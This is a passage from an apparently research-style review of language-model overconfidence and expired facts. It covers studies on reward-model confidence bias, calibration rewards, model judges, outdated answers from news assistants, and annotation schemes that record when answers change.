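General overconfidence does not depend on expired labels. Researchers have measured it mostly on maths, exam and trivia questions, whose answers seldom change. Their results suggest how much overconfidence would remain if a developer kept every label current.

### Reward models and high stated confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, compared two models before and after preference training. One was trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a reward model's scores. The other was trained with DPO (direct preference optimisation), which needs no separate reward model. Both models answered multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings varied before preference training, but afterwards most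 were near the top of the scale.

To look for a cause, the researchers took pairs of answers from a public test for reward models and added a random confidence rating to each answer, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). The reward models consistently scored the same answer higher with a high rating than with a low one, even when it was the worse answer of the original pair.

They then trained Llama 3 8B in several ways. These are the results on CommonsenseQA when the model answered directly, without reasoning first:

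| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.59 |
| PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.58 |
| PPO, some prompts asking for confidence | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.51 |
| PPO-M (corrected reward model) | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.56 |
| PPO-C (corrected reward score) | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.58 |

The paper states that ordinary PPO worsened calibration, but its figures for Llama 3 8B mostly show the opposite. Llama's ECE fell in nine of twelve comparisons across six test sets and two prompt styles. When Mistral 7B answered directly, its ECE rose in five of six comparisons, by at most 0.017. On CommonsenseQA, Llama's accuracy rose by 4.6 points and its ECE fell by 3.5 points. If Llama was overconfident at nearly every confidence level, these changes imply that its average confidence rose by only about one point, from 0.93 to 0.94, and that most of its overconfidence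 was already present after supervised fine-tuning.

The reward model's bias had a larger effect when a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence rating. In that run, accuracy and ECE add up to almost exactly 1 and AUROC is close to chance, which suggests that the model gave the maximum rating nearly every time.

### Two corrections to the reward

PPO-M retrains the reward model on answers with ratings attached. It learns to score a preferred answer higher when the rating is high, and a rejected answer higher when the rating is low. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores:

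adjusted score = s + 2 × (s − recent average score) × (confidence − 0.5)

Here s is the answer's score without its confidence rating, and confidence ranges from 0 to 1. If an answer scores one point below average, the model loses 0.9 points for stating a confidence of 0.95 and gains 0.8 points for stating 0.10.

Both corrections reduced ECE with little change in accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, neither improved AUROC over ordinary PPO, so they lowered confidence without making it better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Zhang and Choi's uniform reduction in confidence had the same limitation.

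Both corrections treat an answer that annotators would prefer as one that deserves confidence, without checking whether it is true. In November 2026, a reward model trained on labels from March 2025 might still score "Olaf Scholz" above average, and PPO-C would then increase the assistant's reward for stating high confidence in it. A correction for general overconfidence could thus reinforce confidence in expired answers, though Leng and colleagues did not test this.

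### Asking for confidence in words

An earlier study, *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), found that asking a model for its confidence can partly repair calibration. The study also found that preference training generally worsened the calibration of token probabilities in Meta's Llama 2 70B. Many commercial assistants did not provide token probabilities, so the researchers asked each question ten times and used the share of replies that gave the most common answer. They compared this share with the probability the model stated with its answer. In another version, the model gave four guesses with a probability for each.

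| Model and test | ECE, repeated answers | ECE, one guess with stated probability | ECE, four guesses with stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, TriviaQA | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.054 |
| ChatGPT, TruthfulQA | 0.451 | 0.389 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4, TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

With four guesses, ECE fell furthest on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, but was still about 0.20. The improvement also varied by model. On science questions, Claude 1's stated probability for a single guess was worse calibrated than the confidence estimated from its repeated answers (0.265 against 0.216).

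Giving several guesses may help because it makes the model consider alternatives, as it does with people. For a volatile fact, the alternatives could include a newer answer, but only if the model has learned it. Tian and colleagues did not examine volatile facts separately.

### Training on answers that cannot expire

Solutions to maths problems don't go out of date, so any overconfidence that comes from training on maths must have a cause other than expiring facts. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B with reinforcement learning on maths problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so it became almost equally sure of every answer.

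Whether calibration worsened depends on the measure. The researchers used positive calibration error, which covers only the groups of answers where confidence exceeds accuracy, and it rose from 0.312 to 0.362 after training. ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248 because accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%. By the formula in the paper, positive calibration error is one part of ECE and could never exceed it. The researchers probably got a higher value because they averaged over the overconfident groups alone.

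All these calibration figures are for token probability. When the model stated its confidence, ECE fell with this training from 0.435 to 0.372, and positive calibration error fell from 0.426 to 0.363. The model overstated its confidence by a wide margin both before and after this training.

A reward for correct answers alone gives the model no incentive to express doubt, and neither does the right-or-wrong grading that Kalai and colleagues criticise. This training used an answer key rather than preference labels, so it shows that reinforcement learning can raise confidence even when every answer in the key is correct and will stay correct.

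### Rewards that score confidence

Developers can also reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. The RLCR method does this with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). For a wrong answer, the penalty is 0.90 if the model stated 0.95 confidence and 0.30 if it stated 0.55.

Ma and colleagues compared RLCR with ordinary training and with their own method, DCPO. The table shows averages over five maths tests on which the models stated their confidence.

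| Training of Qwen3 8B | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

Training with RLCR reduced accuracy by 0.9 points compared with the ordinary reward. The gap was 3.9 points when the ordinarily trained model did not have to state its confidence. The loss was concentrated in harder tests. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult 30-problem school competition, accuracy fell from 40.0% to 32.8%, or by about two problems. On a coding test it fell from 32.0% to 26.7%, and on an easier maths set it rose slightly.

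The researchers attribute the loss to a conflict between the two goals. In an overconfident model, the adjustments that make right answers more probable also tend to raise confidence, while the calibration reward pushes it down. DCPO avoids much of this conflict by rewarding the solution and the confidence statement separately, so each reward changes only the probabilities of its own tokens. It scores the stated confidence against a target that combines whether that answer was right with how many of the model's attempts at the same problem were right.

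Under an answer key from March 2025, a model that stated 0.95 confidence in "Olaf Scholz" as Germany's chancellor would receive almost no Brier penalty, while stating 0.95 for "Friedrich Merz" would bring a penalty of 0.90. The model would learn to state high confidence in the old answer and low confidence in the new one.

### Components that raise stated confidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) traced stated confidence to particular parts of two small models, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. When a model was confidently wrong, the researchers replaced its answer with the correct one and looked for the parts of the network that changed the rating. They focused on cases where the replacement sharply lowered the model's confidence.

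A small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, accounted for much of the inflated confidence, and these components were largely the same across three test sets. Weakening the influence of ten components reduced ECE on PopQA, a set of factual questions, from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama. The gains were smaller on multiple-choice exam questions.

These components responded when the model had committed to an answer, largely regardless of whether the answer was correct. If the same holds for volatile facts, the components would raise confidence in "Olaf Scholz" just as much after he left office as before. Zhao and colleagues suggest that later training may strengthen this tendency, but they did not compare the models with versions from before that training.

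### Judges and answers that used to be right

Reward models and model judges can have outdated knowledge of their own. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a judge whose knowledge of pandemic guidelines is out of date. The example is hypothetical and not based on an experiment.

No published study appears to test whether reward models prefer an outdated answer to the current one. *Style-Debiased DPO* comes close by applying preference training to facts that change and checking whether the model gives the right answer for the period in question, but it measures accuracy rather than confidence.

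Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) ran the closest test of judges in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*. They used 48 internet standards that a newer document had replaced. Each question asked which document specified a topic as of a given date, and the answer cited the old one, so it was right if the date fell before the replacement and wrong if it fell after.

The four judges received the titles, dates and summaries of both documents, but no sentence that mentioned the replacement. GPT-5.5 caught 46 of the 48 outdated answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 43, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 37, and the smaller Gemma 4 26B caught 31. The judges almost never rejected the same answers for dates when those answers were still right. In a pilot, the older Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 outdated answers but also rejected 43 that were right for their date. A test without dated controls would have missed those wrong rejections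 and rated the model highly.

The judges did much worse when an official-looking record omitted the replacement. Of 24 such cases, Gemini caught 1, down from 23, GPT-5.5 caught 9, down from 23, Claude caught 9, down from 17, and Gemma caught none, down from 13. Changing the record's wording to the truthful "no replacement recorded" barely helped. Warning that the record was incomplete restored most of the catches for every judge except Gemma, but it also brought back false alarms about documents still in force.

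These judges saw a date in the question and evidence of the newer document. A reward model usually has neither, so it would probably have more trouble recognising expired answers.

A current answer key may not fully solve the problem either. In *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), thirteen model judges graded answers against a reference answer, which the researchers sometimes replaced with an incorrect one. The judges often rejected answers that matched the new reference because it conflicted with what they had learned in training. With plausible replacements on Natural Questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 96.9% to 83.9%, while GPT-5's fell only from 99.5% to 98.3%. By analogy, an older judge might reject "Friedrich Merz" even if his name were in the key. However, Lee and colleagues found a weaker effect for fast-changing facts, possibly because the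 judges were less confident about them.

### Confidence tests that leave out change

Some recent assistants state their confidence quite accurately on questions with stable answers. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, measured an ECE of 0.029 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.048 for Claude Sonnet 5, on 99 TriviaQA questions each. They note that their study does not cover claims whose truth changes over time, so a developer can't assume these low figures also apply to questions about office-holders or prices.

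Including claims that can expire would require dated answer keys, because an error in the key can make a model look overconfident. Meyer and colleagues checked every apparent error by hand and found seven right answers that automatic scoring had marked wrong. One reference answer listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors instead of eight. After they corrected these scores and removed one disputed question, measured accuracy rose from 86% to 91% for DeepSeek and from 88% to 92% for Claude, and calibration also looked better. An expired key would likewise penalise a confident current answer, and it would hide overconfidence in an outdated one.

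Repeating a question is not a reliable way to catch a model's errors. Four of DeepSeek's nine errors recurred in all three further attempts, and an outdated fact that a model has learned well could recur just as consistently.

### How general overconfidence and expiry could combine

No study has varied both the amount of preference training and the age of the labels, so how their effects combine can only be inferred. In the simplest case, the effects add. The earlier formula for excess confidence was (c − a) + a(1 − S), where c is confidence, a is accuracy on the label date and S is the share of right answers that are still right. Suppose training raises confidence from 0.88 to 0.98 while accuracy on the label date stays at 0.80. After two years, with S at 0.61, the excess rises from 0.08 + 0.31 to 0.18 + 0.31. The 0.31 due to expiry stays the same because it doesn't depend on c.

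If training also raises accuracy to 0.90, the sum is 0.08 + 0.35. General overconfidence is smaller, but the model has more correct answers that can become wrong as facts change.

The effects could also reinforce each other. A model might start out less confident about office-holders than about chemical symbols. Training that pushes all confidence towards the maximum, as it did for Qwen3 8B on maths, would remove much of that useful difference.

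Elbadry and colleagues found that the information about changed facts in a model's activations was almost entirely separate from the signals for correctness and uncertainty. When they removed those two signals, their classifier detected changed facts about as well as before. Lowering a model's confidence in all its answers would therefore probably reduce its total overconfidence but leave it nearly as sure of an expired fact as of one that still holds.

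## Outdated answers from assistants in use

Assistants on the market can usually search the web, unlike most of the models in these experiments. Search lets an assistant correct an old fact without retraining, but some answers are still out of date. Outside testers see little more than the finished answer, so they have mostly counted errors and have not measured confidence.

### News questions in spring 2025

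The broadest test of this kind is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers against the facts on the day of each answer. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, most often with sources, and a significant accuracy problem in 20%.

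Outdated facts make up an unknown part of that 20%. The report calls them one of the most common issues but gives no separate count. Its detailed results imply an upper limit of 464 answers (17%), which is how many had a significant factual error when answers that only misquoted someone are excluded. That group also includes answers with wrong causes and misread sources.

One of the common questions was "Who is the Pope?" Francis had died on 21 April, and Leo XIV had succeeded him. In the last days of May, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each gave at least one answer that named Francis. Copilot named him even though the same answer included the date of his death. The broadcasters collected up to 92 answers to this question. The report describes three wrong ones but does not give the total number of wrong answers.

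*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, from the German international broadcaster DW, reports that DW journalists found notable flaws in 53% of the answers they rated and accuracy problems in 29%. ChatGPT named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor about a month after Friedrich Merz replaced him. It also named Jens Stoltenberg as NATO's secretary general, although Mark Rutte had taken over the previous October.

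In the report's example of a law, Gemini misdescribed a change rather than missing it. It told the BBC that it would become illegal to buy disposable vapes, when the new law banned their sale and supply. Pęzik and colleagues give a clearer case of an outdated rule. They asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood called for action. The model relied on older US standards with higher limits, did not mention that the EU had adopted that level as its limit in February 2024, and expressed no uncertainty.

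Some of the errors the EBU and BBC describe came from old pages. Copilot said a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. In other cases the assistant misused a current page. In May 2025, Gemini described Donald Trump's re-election as a possibility while citing a White House page that had the correct information.

The journalists commented on the assistants' confident tone but did not measure confidence. The closest figure is the refusal rate, which was 0.5% (17 of 3,113 questions), compared with 3% in a BBC test about six months earlier. The report also cites NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, which found that chatbots' non-response rate on news topics fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later, as the chatbots adopted web search. Search may therefore have reduced abstention as well as errors. But a low refusal rate does not establish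 overconfidence, because an assistant can answer every question and still hedge the doubtful answers.

### Voting answers in 2026

Voting rules change often, and a person who relies on an old deadline may be unable to vote. Nix (2026), in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, reported a study of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude before the US midterm elections. Nearly a third of their answers about voting were incomplete or outdated.

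This figure combines outdated answers with incomplete ones, so it does not show what share of them had once been correct. It is also an error rate, so it does not measure how confident the chatbots were.

### Changes that the request does not mention

A question about the Pope makes clear which fact to look up, but many requests depend on a fact that the user never mentions. Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026), in *BLINDTOCHANGE*, tested whether models with web search check such facts. They compiled a list of deaths and departures from office between February and June 2026, all after the knowledge cutoffs of the eight models they tested.

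Each event had a direct and an indirect question. One direct question was whether Anne Hidalgo was currently mayor of Paris. The matching indirect question was which leaders of major European capitals could sign a pledge on behalf of their cities at a summit on the "15-minute city", an urban planning idea. Hidalgo was an obvious choice until she left office on 28 March 2026. The researchers kept an indirect question only if the model, with search turned off, recommended the outdated person in all three attempts. If the model left that person out with search turned on, it had probably learned of the change by searching.

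The table shows the share of correct answers for three of the models when they used their developers' own search tools. "Effort" is how much reasoning the researchers allowed before an answer.

| Model | Effort | Deaths, direct | Deaths, indirect | Offices, direct | Offices, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Low | 99.0% | 57.5% | 86.0% | 76.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | High | 100% | 92.0% | 98.5% | 93.5% |
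| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 99.5% | 54.0% | 99.5% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 100% | 87.5% | 99.5% | 85.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Low | 96.0% | 58.5% | 97.7% | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | High | 96.5% | 69.0% | 96.0% | 85.7% |

At high effort, search nearly solved the problem for these three models when the question named the fact, but a gap remained on indirect questions. Across the six models that ran with their developers' search tools, the median gap for deaths fell from 40.5 points at low effort to 27.5 at high effort, and the median gap for offices fell from 18.7 to 15.0. Phukan and colleagues suggest that models check offices more readily because office-holders change routinely.

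Most of the failures on deaths happened because the model never ran a search that could have revealed the death. In additional runs where every model used the same search tool, which logged each query, this was true of at least three quarters of these failures in 13 of 15 combinations of model and effort. Claude Opus 4.7 ran no search on 68% of the questions about deaths at low effort and 23% at high effort. When it searched at least twice, it was right almost 80% of the time at either setting.

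The instructions for these runs included the current date, the model's cutoff, and a direction to search before answering questions that might be time-sensitive. A request for someone to write a foreword does not look time-sensitive, even though it depends on that person being alive.

More reasoning helped mainly because it led to more searching. On deaths, moving from low to high reasoning effort cut failures without a relevant search by 28.9 points and raised accuracy by 28.1 points. Telling a model to verify everything would probably help too, but Phukan and colleagues point out that the model would have to list its unstated assumptions and check each one for every person it considered. It would then have to check the replacements. The model would still miss some changes. In their example, a drought drives the animals away from a safari reserve, and an assistant that confirms the reserve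 is open would still recommend it.

These failure rates don't apply to ordinary use, because the researchers chose requests that each model would get wrong without searching. The study measured accuracy, not confidence. On direct questions it counted an uncertain answer as wrong, so expressing doubt couldn't improve a model's score. Recommending Hidalgo without checking looks like false confidence, and it fits Elbadry and colleagues' finding that models are barely less confident about facts that have changed. But a model might also skip the check to save effort, whatever its confidence.

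### When the search result is out of date

Searching can also make an answer worse. *Stale-Document Poisoning* gave models a single outdated document about a question whose accepted answer had reversed. It counted a failure only if the model had answered correctly without the document. One such reversal, in medicine, was about routinely using beta-blockers after certain heart attacks, which was once standard advice.

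GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly on its own. When given one outdated document, it abandoned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers (89%). The paper presents this as a stress test, so the 89% does not estimate how often search misleads the model in everyday use.

Prompt wording made a large difference in other models. With a neutral label on the document and no instruction to follow it, a Llama model lost 30% of its correct answers and a Qwen model lost 37%. When the prompt instructed them to follow the document if it conflicted with their own answers, the losses rose to 66% and 75%. A model that gives the old answer under that instruction is partly following the prompt, so the neutral prompt is a better guide to ordinary search.

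The models followed current documents in 97 to 100% of trials, so their tendency to follow documents helps when the document is up to date. They had difficulty telling current documents from outdated ones, and dates alone helped little. On 50 questions, the researchers kept the old document and changed only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering. The document still applied on one date but not the other, yet the models' answers changed only modestly. When the prompt also stated when the old advice had stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B switched to the new answer on all 50 questions, and Llama 3.1 70B switched on 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less.

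A search system can also rank documents by date as well as relevance, to help put the current one first. The researchers tested this with one current and two outdated documents, and it reduced the failure rate by 4.6 to 10.0 points when the dates were accurate. The gain was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could favour an outdated document.

The study mainly counted changed answers. Some experiments also measured how strongly a model's internal scores favoured one answer over another, but the study did not test whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

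### One wrong name, several possible causes

None of these studies can show that feedback labels caused an outdated answer. For example, at least four causes would lead ChatGPT to answer "Olaf Scholz."

- **Pretraining.** The ChatGPT version in the broadcasters' test ran on GPT-4o. Pęzik and colleagues tested an August 2024 version of that model and found that its knowledge of the news dropped sharply at the end of October 2023. Scholz was chancellor then, Stoltenberg led NATO and Francis was Pope.
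- **Feedback labels.** Annotators who wrote or judged answers about the chancellor in 2024 would also have approved "Olaf Scholz".
- **Retrieval.** A search could have returned an article from before May 2025, or the model could have misread a newer article that mentioned both men.
- **Prompts.** The broadcasters began each question by asking the assistant to use their own organisation's sources where possible, which may have steered it towards older articles. The developer's hidden instructions could also have mattered, for example by leaving out the date.

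A single answer wrongly naming Scholz is weak evidence for choosing between these explanations. Suppose a model trained without any expired labels would name him 80% of the time, and the same model trained with them would do so 90% of the time. One such answer multiplies the odds in favour of expired labels by only 0.90 ÷ 0.80 = 1.125. An outside tester could ask the question a thousand times to estimate how often the assistant names Scholz, but still wouldn't know how often it would have named him without the expired labels.

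Some study designs rule out some of the possible causes. Phukan and colleagues turned search off first, so they knew that the model's outdated recommendation came from something it had learned, but not whether the source was pretraining text or feedback. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, the model gave the current answer until it was given the old document, so an expired label about that fact is an unlikely cause. Feedback training might still have made the model too likely to rely on documents, but the paper does not attribute the failures specifically to training after pretraining.

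Confidence is just as hard to trace, because it also depends on the prompt and the tools. Pęzik and colleagues told models not to speculate and to write "I don't know" when they did not know the answer. Under that prompt, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99% of questions about events after their knowledge dropped off. Both models powered assistants in the broadcasters' test, where refusals were very rare. The comparison is loose because the questions differed and the assistants could search, but training data alone clearly does not determine how readily an assistant answers.

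Outsiders don't have a commercial assistant's feedback data or earlier versions, so they cannot compare it with the same model trained without expired labels. If an assistant gave a name that became correct only after its pretraining cutoff, that would suggest it learned the name in later training. But Scholz, Stoltenberg and Francis all took office well before GPT-4o's knowledge dropped off, so it could have learned their names in pretraining.

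## How annotators can record that an answer will change

A developer can trace an outdated answer to a feedback label only if the label is dated, and can catch the label in time only if someone noted that the answer would change. Preference datasets often include timestamps, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), but a timestamp doesn't show how long an answer will stay correct.

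When Meta trained the chat version of Llama 2 in 2023, it collected about 1,000 demonstrations tied to dates, for questions such as how long ago Barack Obama became president. Each had the date on which someone supposedly asked the question and the date of the event, before which the question would make no sense. These dates show when an answer starts to apply but not when it expires. Benchmark builders have tried more schemes, because an expired reference answer makes their scores inaccurate.

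### Leaving changeable questions out

OpenAI avoided the problem in SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, by excluding questions whose answers can change. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen et al., 2024) describes the rule. Annotators could not ask who Meredith's partner is in the television series *Grey's Anatomy*, but they could ask who it is in season 13. They could not add "as of 2023" to a question, because the researchers thought this would make the dataset contrived.

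ChatGPT screened the questions and sent suspect ones back for revision. A second annotator then answered each question independently and judged whether its answer would stay the same over time. The researchers dropped questions whose answers this annotator expected to change. After a third annotator answered 1,000 of the remaining questions, the researchers estimated that about 3% of the benchmark was faulty. The most common faults were ambiguous questions, conflicting sources and multiple right answers.

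A feedback set built this way would contain few expired labels, but it would not train an assistant on questions about current office-holders or prices. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a looser rule that also allows questions that state a date, such as who was US president in 1995. That rule still excludes the undated questions that users are likely to ask.

### A yes-or-no mark

Pletenev and colleagues kept the changeable questions and marked them. Their dataset, EverGreenQA, has 4,757 questions in seven languages. Most of the questions came from users of a chat assistant, and GPT-4.1 translated them from Russian. Trained linguists marked each question as evergreen or mutable and looked up sources to write an answer. Because most of the users' questions were mutable, the researchers added 1,449 questions that GPT-4.1 wrote and the linguists checked.

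The guidelines treat most facts that have stayed the same for 20 to 30 years as established, and leave unclear cases to common sense. For example, they class the largest lakes on Earth as evergreen and the country with the longest railway as mutable. A team leader oversaw the marking, but the paper doesn't report how often the linguists agreed with one another.

Marking an answer as mutable also doesn't record when the answer will change. The year of the last solar eclipse and the name of a president are both mutable, but astronomers know the dates of future eclipses, while nobody knows when a president might resign.

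To apply the mark automatically, the researchers trained a small classifier called EG-E5. They measured it by F1, which falls from 1 as a classifier misses cases or raises false alarms. EG-E5 averaged 0.906 across the seven languages, compared with 0.875 for Llama 3.1 70B, the strongest rival, and 0.807 for GPT-4.1. These test questions came from the same source as EG-E5's training questions. On questions from another dataset, FreshQA, it scored 0.848.

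A model's own uncertainty is a poor substitute for the mark because it correlates only weakly with changeability. GPT-4o's decisions to search the web correlated much more closely, at 0.66 and 0.77 with the linguists' and the classifier's marks.

### The claim of better calibration

Pletenev and colleagues also report that marking questions as evergreen helps predict whether a model's answer is right. They trained predictors on five measures of Llama 3.1 8B's uncertainty, with and without EG-E5's estimate of whether a question was evergreen. According to the paper, adding the estimate gave the best result in 16 of 18 settings and improved calibration.

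The 18 settings are six question sets with three measures each. In the paper's results, the best score with the estimate was higher than the best score without it in 13 settings, equal in three and lower in two. Only six settings use the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), the measure that the paper links to calibration. PRR tracks how much average answer quality improves as one discards the most uncertain answers.

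| Question set | Best PRR without the estimate | Best PRR with the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| SQuAD | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| TriviaQA | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| HotpotQA | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| MuSiQue | 0.86 | 0.87 |

With 500 questions per set, differences this small could be due to chance. Adding the estimate to each uncertainty measure raised PRR in 14 of 30 comparisons and lowered it in nine.

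PRR also depends only on how a predictor ranks the answers. A model that assigned 0.95 confidence to every right answer and 0.90 to every wrong one would rank them perfectly and still be badly overconfident about the wrong ones. The result is therefore weak evidence that the mark improves ranking, and no evidence that it lowers ECE.

### Speed classes and timelines

FreshQA, the dataset from *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023), sorts questions by how fast their answers change. Researchers and freelancers wrote its 600 questions, which fall into four categories: never-changing, slow-changing (the answer typically changes over several years), fast-changing (it typically changes within a year) and false-premise. The writers also noted the year in which each answer last changed and linked to a source. Each question has an expected date for its next review, and the dataset excludes questions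 whose answers are likely to change more than once a week.

Two of the researchers agreed on 96% to 99% of a sample of judgements when grading models' answers, but the paper gives no agreement figure for the classes.

A question's class can also depend on when it is labeled. One question that FreshQA classes as never-changing asks whether Virginia Woolf's novel *To the Lighthouse* has entered the public domain in the United States, which it did in 2023. An annotator in 2022 would have answered no, and that label would have expired on a date already fixed by law. FreshQA allows for such cases by reclassifying questions, so someone has to keep maintaining the dataset.

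Instead of assigning a question to a class, annotators can record a timeline of its answers. For *SituatedQA* (2021), Zhang and Choi asked crowdworkers whether the answer to each question depended on when someone asked it, with "yes", "maybe" and "no" as the options. A question counted as changeable only if at least two annotators agreed that its answer did depend on this. The researchers discarded the 11% of questions on which annotators were split or mostly chose "maybe". Crowdworkers then used a February 2021 copy of Wikipedia to write down the current and previous answers to the changeable questions, with their start and end dates. Other workers checked the timelines in the development and test sets.

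Agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.62 for whether an answer changes and 0.57 for the timeline check. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

A timeline gives an end date for the previous answer but usually not for the current one. It does show how long the previous answer held, which is some guide to how long the current one will.

Software can use Wikidata's start and end dates to build timelines of who held an office. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* did this and automatically checked for vacancies and for posts with more than one holder, but nobody checked every record by hand. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) had a language model write records with the answer before a change, the answer after it and the year. Its instructions ruled out slow or unclear transitions, which would exclude a gradually rising price.

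### Truth on a stated date

JSFactCheckBench, a Japanese benchmark from *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), ties each judgement to a reference date. It uses 1,913 claims from language models' answers to 85 questions. Annotators judged whether web sources supported or refuted each claim as of that date, normally the day the researchers collected the sources. They also recorded the link, the passage they relied on and the time of annotation.

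Because the label is dated, it can always be checked against what was true on 15 February 2026, but the date doesn't show when the claim will stop being true. The researchers did sort the questions by stability. They found 46 with static answers, 18 with answers that could change over a year to a decade or so, and 21 with answers that could change within a year. They warn that both the labels and the evidence will need periodic updates.

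| Scheme | What annotators record about time | Reported labour | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Whether the answer is timeless; others removed | Two annotators per question | A third annotator matched 94.4% of 1,000 answers |
| EverGreenQA | Evergreen or mutable | Not given | Not given |
| FreshQA | Speed class and year of last change | $2 per question for freelancers | Not given for the classes |
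| SituatedQA | Current and previous answers, with dates | Not given | Kappa of 0.62 for changeability, 0.57 for timelines |
| JSFactCheckBench | Date for which the judgement holds | $7.50 and nine minutes per claim, for three annotators | 94% on 50 rechecked claims |

The agreement figures are not comparable because the people who rechecked the 50 Japanese claims already had the deciding passage, while SituatedQA's annotators had to know or guess whether a fact changes. Of the five, only SituatedQA has a published figure for agreement on that question.

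### A record for one label

The record format below combines the useful parts of these schemes for feedback labels, but it is not a tested standard. The chancellor label is the one from March 2025, and the two Japanese answers rest on evidence that Niwa and colleagues' annotators used. The source dates and re-check dates are invented.

| Field | Office-holder | Price | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Olaf Scholz is German chancellor | Calling an ambulance in Japan is free | Japan exempts ¥1.1 million a year from gift tax |
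| Label date | 10 March 2025 | 15 February 2026 | 15 February 2026 |
| Source date | 7 March 2025 | Page undated | 22 December 2025 |
| Start of validity | December 2021 | Not found | 1 January 2001 |
| Known or expected end | Expected within months | None known | None announced |
| Jurisdiction | Germany | Japan | Japan, national tax |
| Re-check date | 10 April 2025, then monthly | 15 July 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

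Germany had held an election on 23 February 2025, and the parties were in talks about a new government, so an annotator could expect a new chancellor without knowing the date. Monthly checks would have found Scholz still in office on 10 April and Merz in his place on 10 May, four days after the change. Without checks, the label would have been wrong for 572 days by 29 November 2026. A model trained in April 2025 would still have learned Scholz's name, but the developer could have corrected or removed the label before training the next model.

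The ambulance fee has no scheduled end, so the re-check date has to come from an estimate of how often such fees change. If they change at a constant rate of r times a year, the chance of a change reaches 10% after

t = 0.105 ÷ r years

At the rate used in earlier examples, 0.25 changes a year, a fact reaches a 10% chance of having changed after about five months. For a fact that changes once in 40 years on average, this takes just over four years. A developer who can tolerate more expired labels could set the threshold above 10% and check less often.

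For the gift tax, the natural re-check date is the start of the next tax year. Niwa and colleagues' annotators checked a slightly different claim, that nobody had announced a decision to abolish the exemption in 2024. Claims that something has not happened are hard to source. Under the benchmark's guidelines, annotators accepted such a claim if none of the pages they had been given mentioned the event. A single announcement can make such a label wrong, so the label needs an early re-check.

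The source date helps distinguish expired labels from labels that were already out of date when written. If an annotator named Scholz as Germany's chancellor on 10 June 2025 and cited a page from April, a reviewer could see that the page was older than Merz's election. The start of validity shows how long a fact had already lasted, a factor that the duration formula tested on SituatedQA left out. "None known" in the end field must not mean "never", or a developer would treat every unforeseen change as impossible.

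Recording the jurisdiction lets a developer find all the labels that one event may have affected. *ViAdminShift* (2026) is a benchmark built around Vietnam's administrative reform of 2025. It stores the answers from before the reform and includes unchanged units as a control. For an event like this reform, a developer could use the jurisdiction field to find every label about Vietnamese administration and check them together.

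Wikipedia editors can tag a statement with "as of" and a date, which puts the article on a list of pages with potentially dated statements. The tag prompts someone to check the statement again, but it has no field for the date the statement is expected to stop being true.

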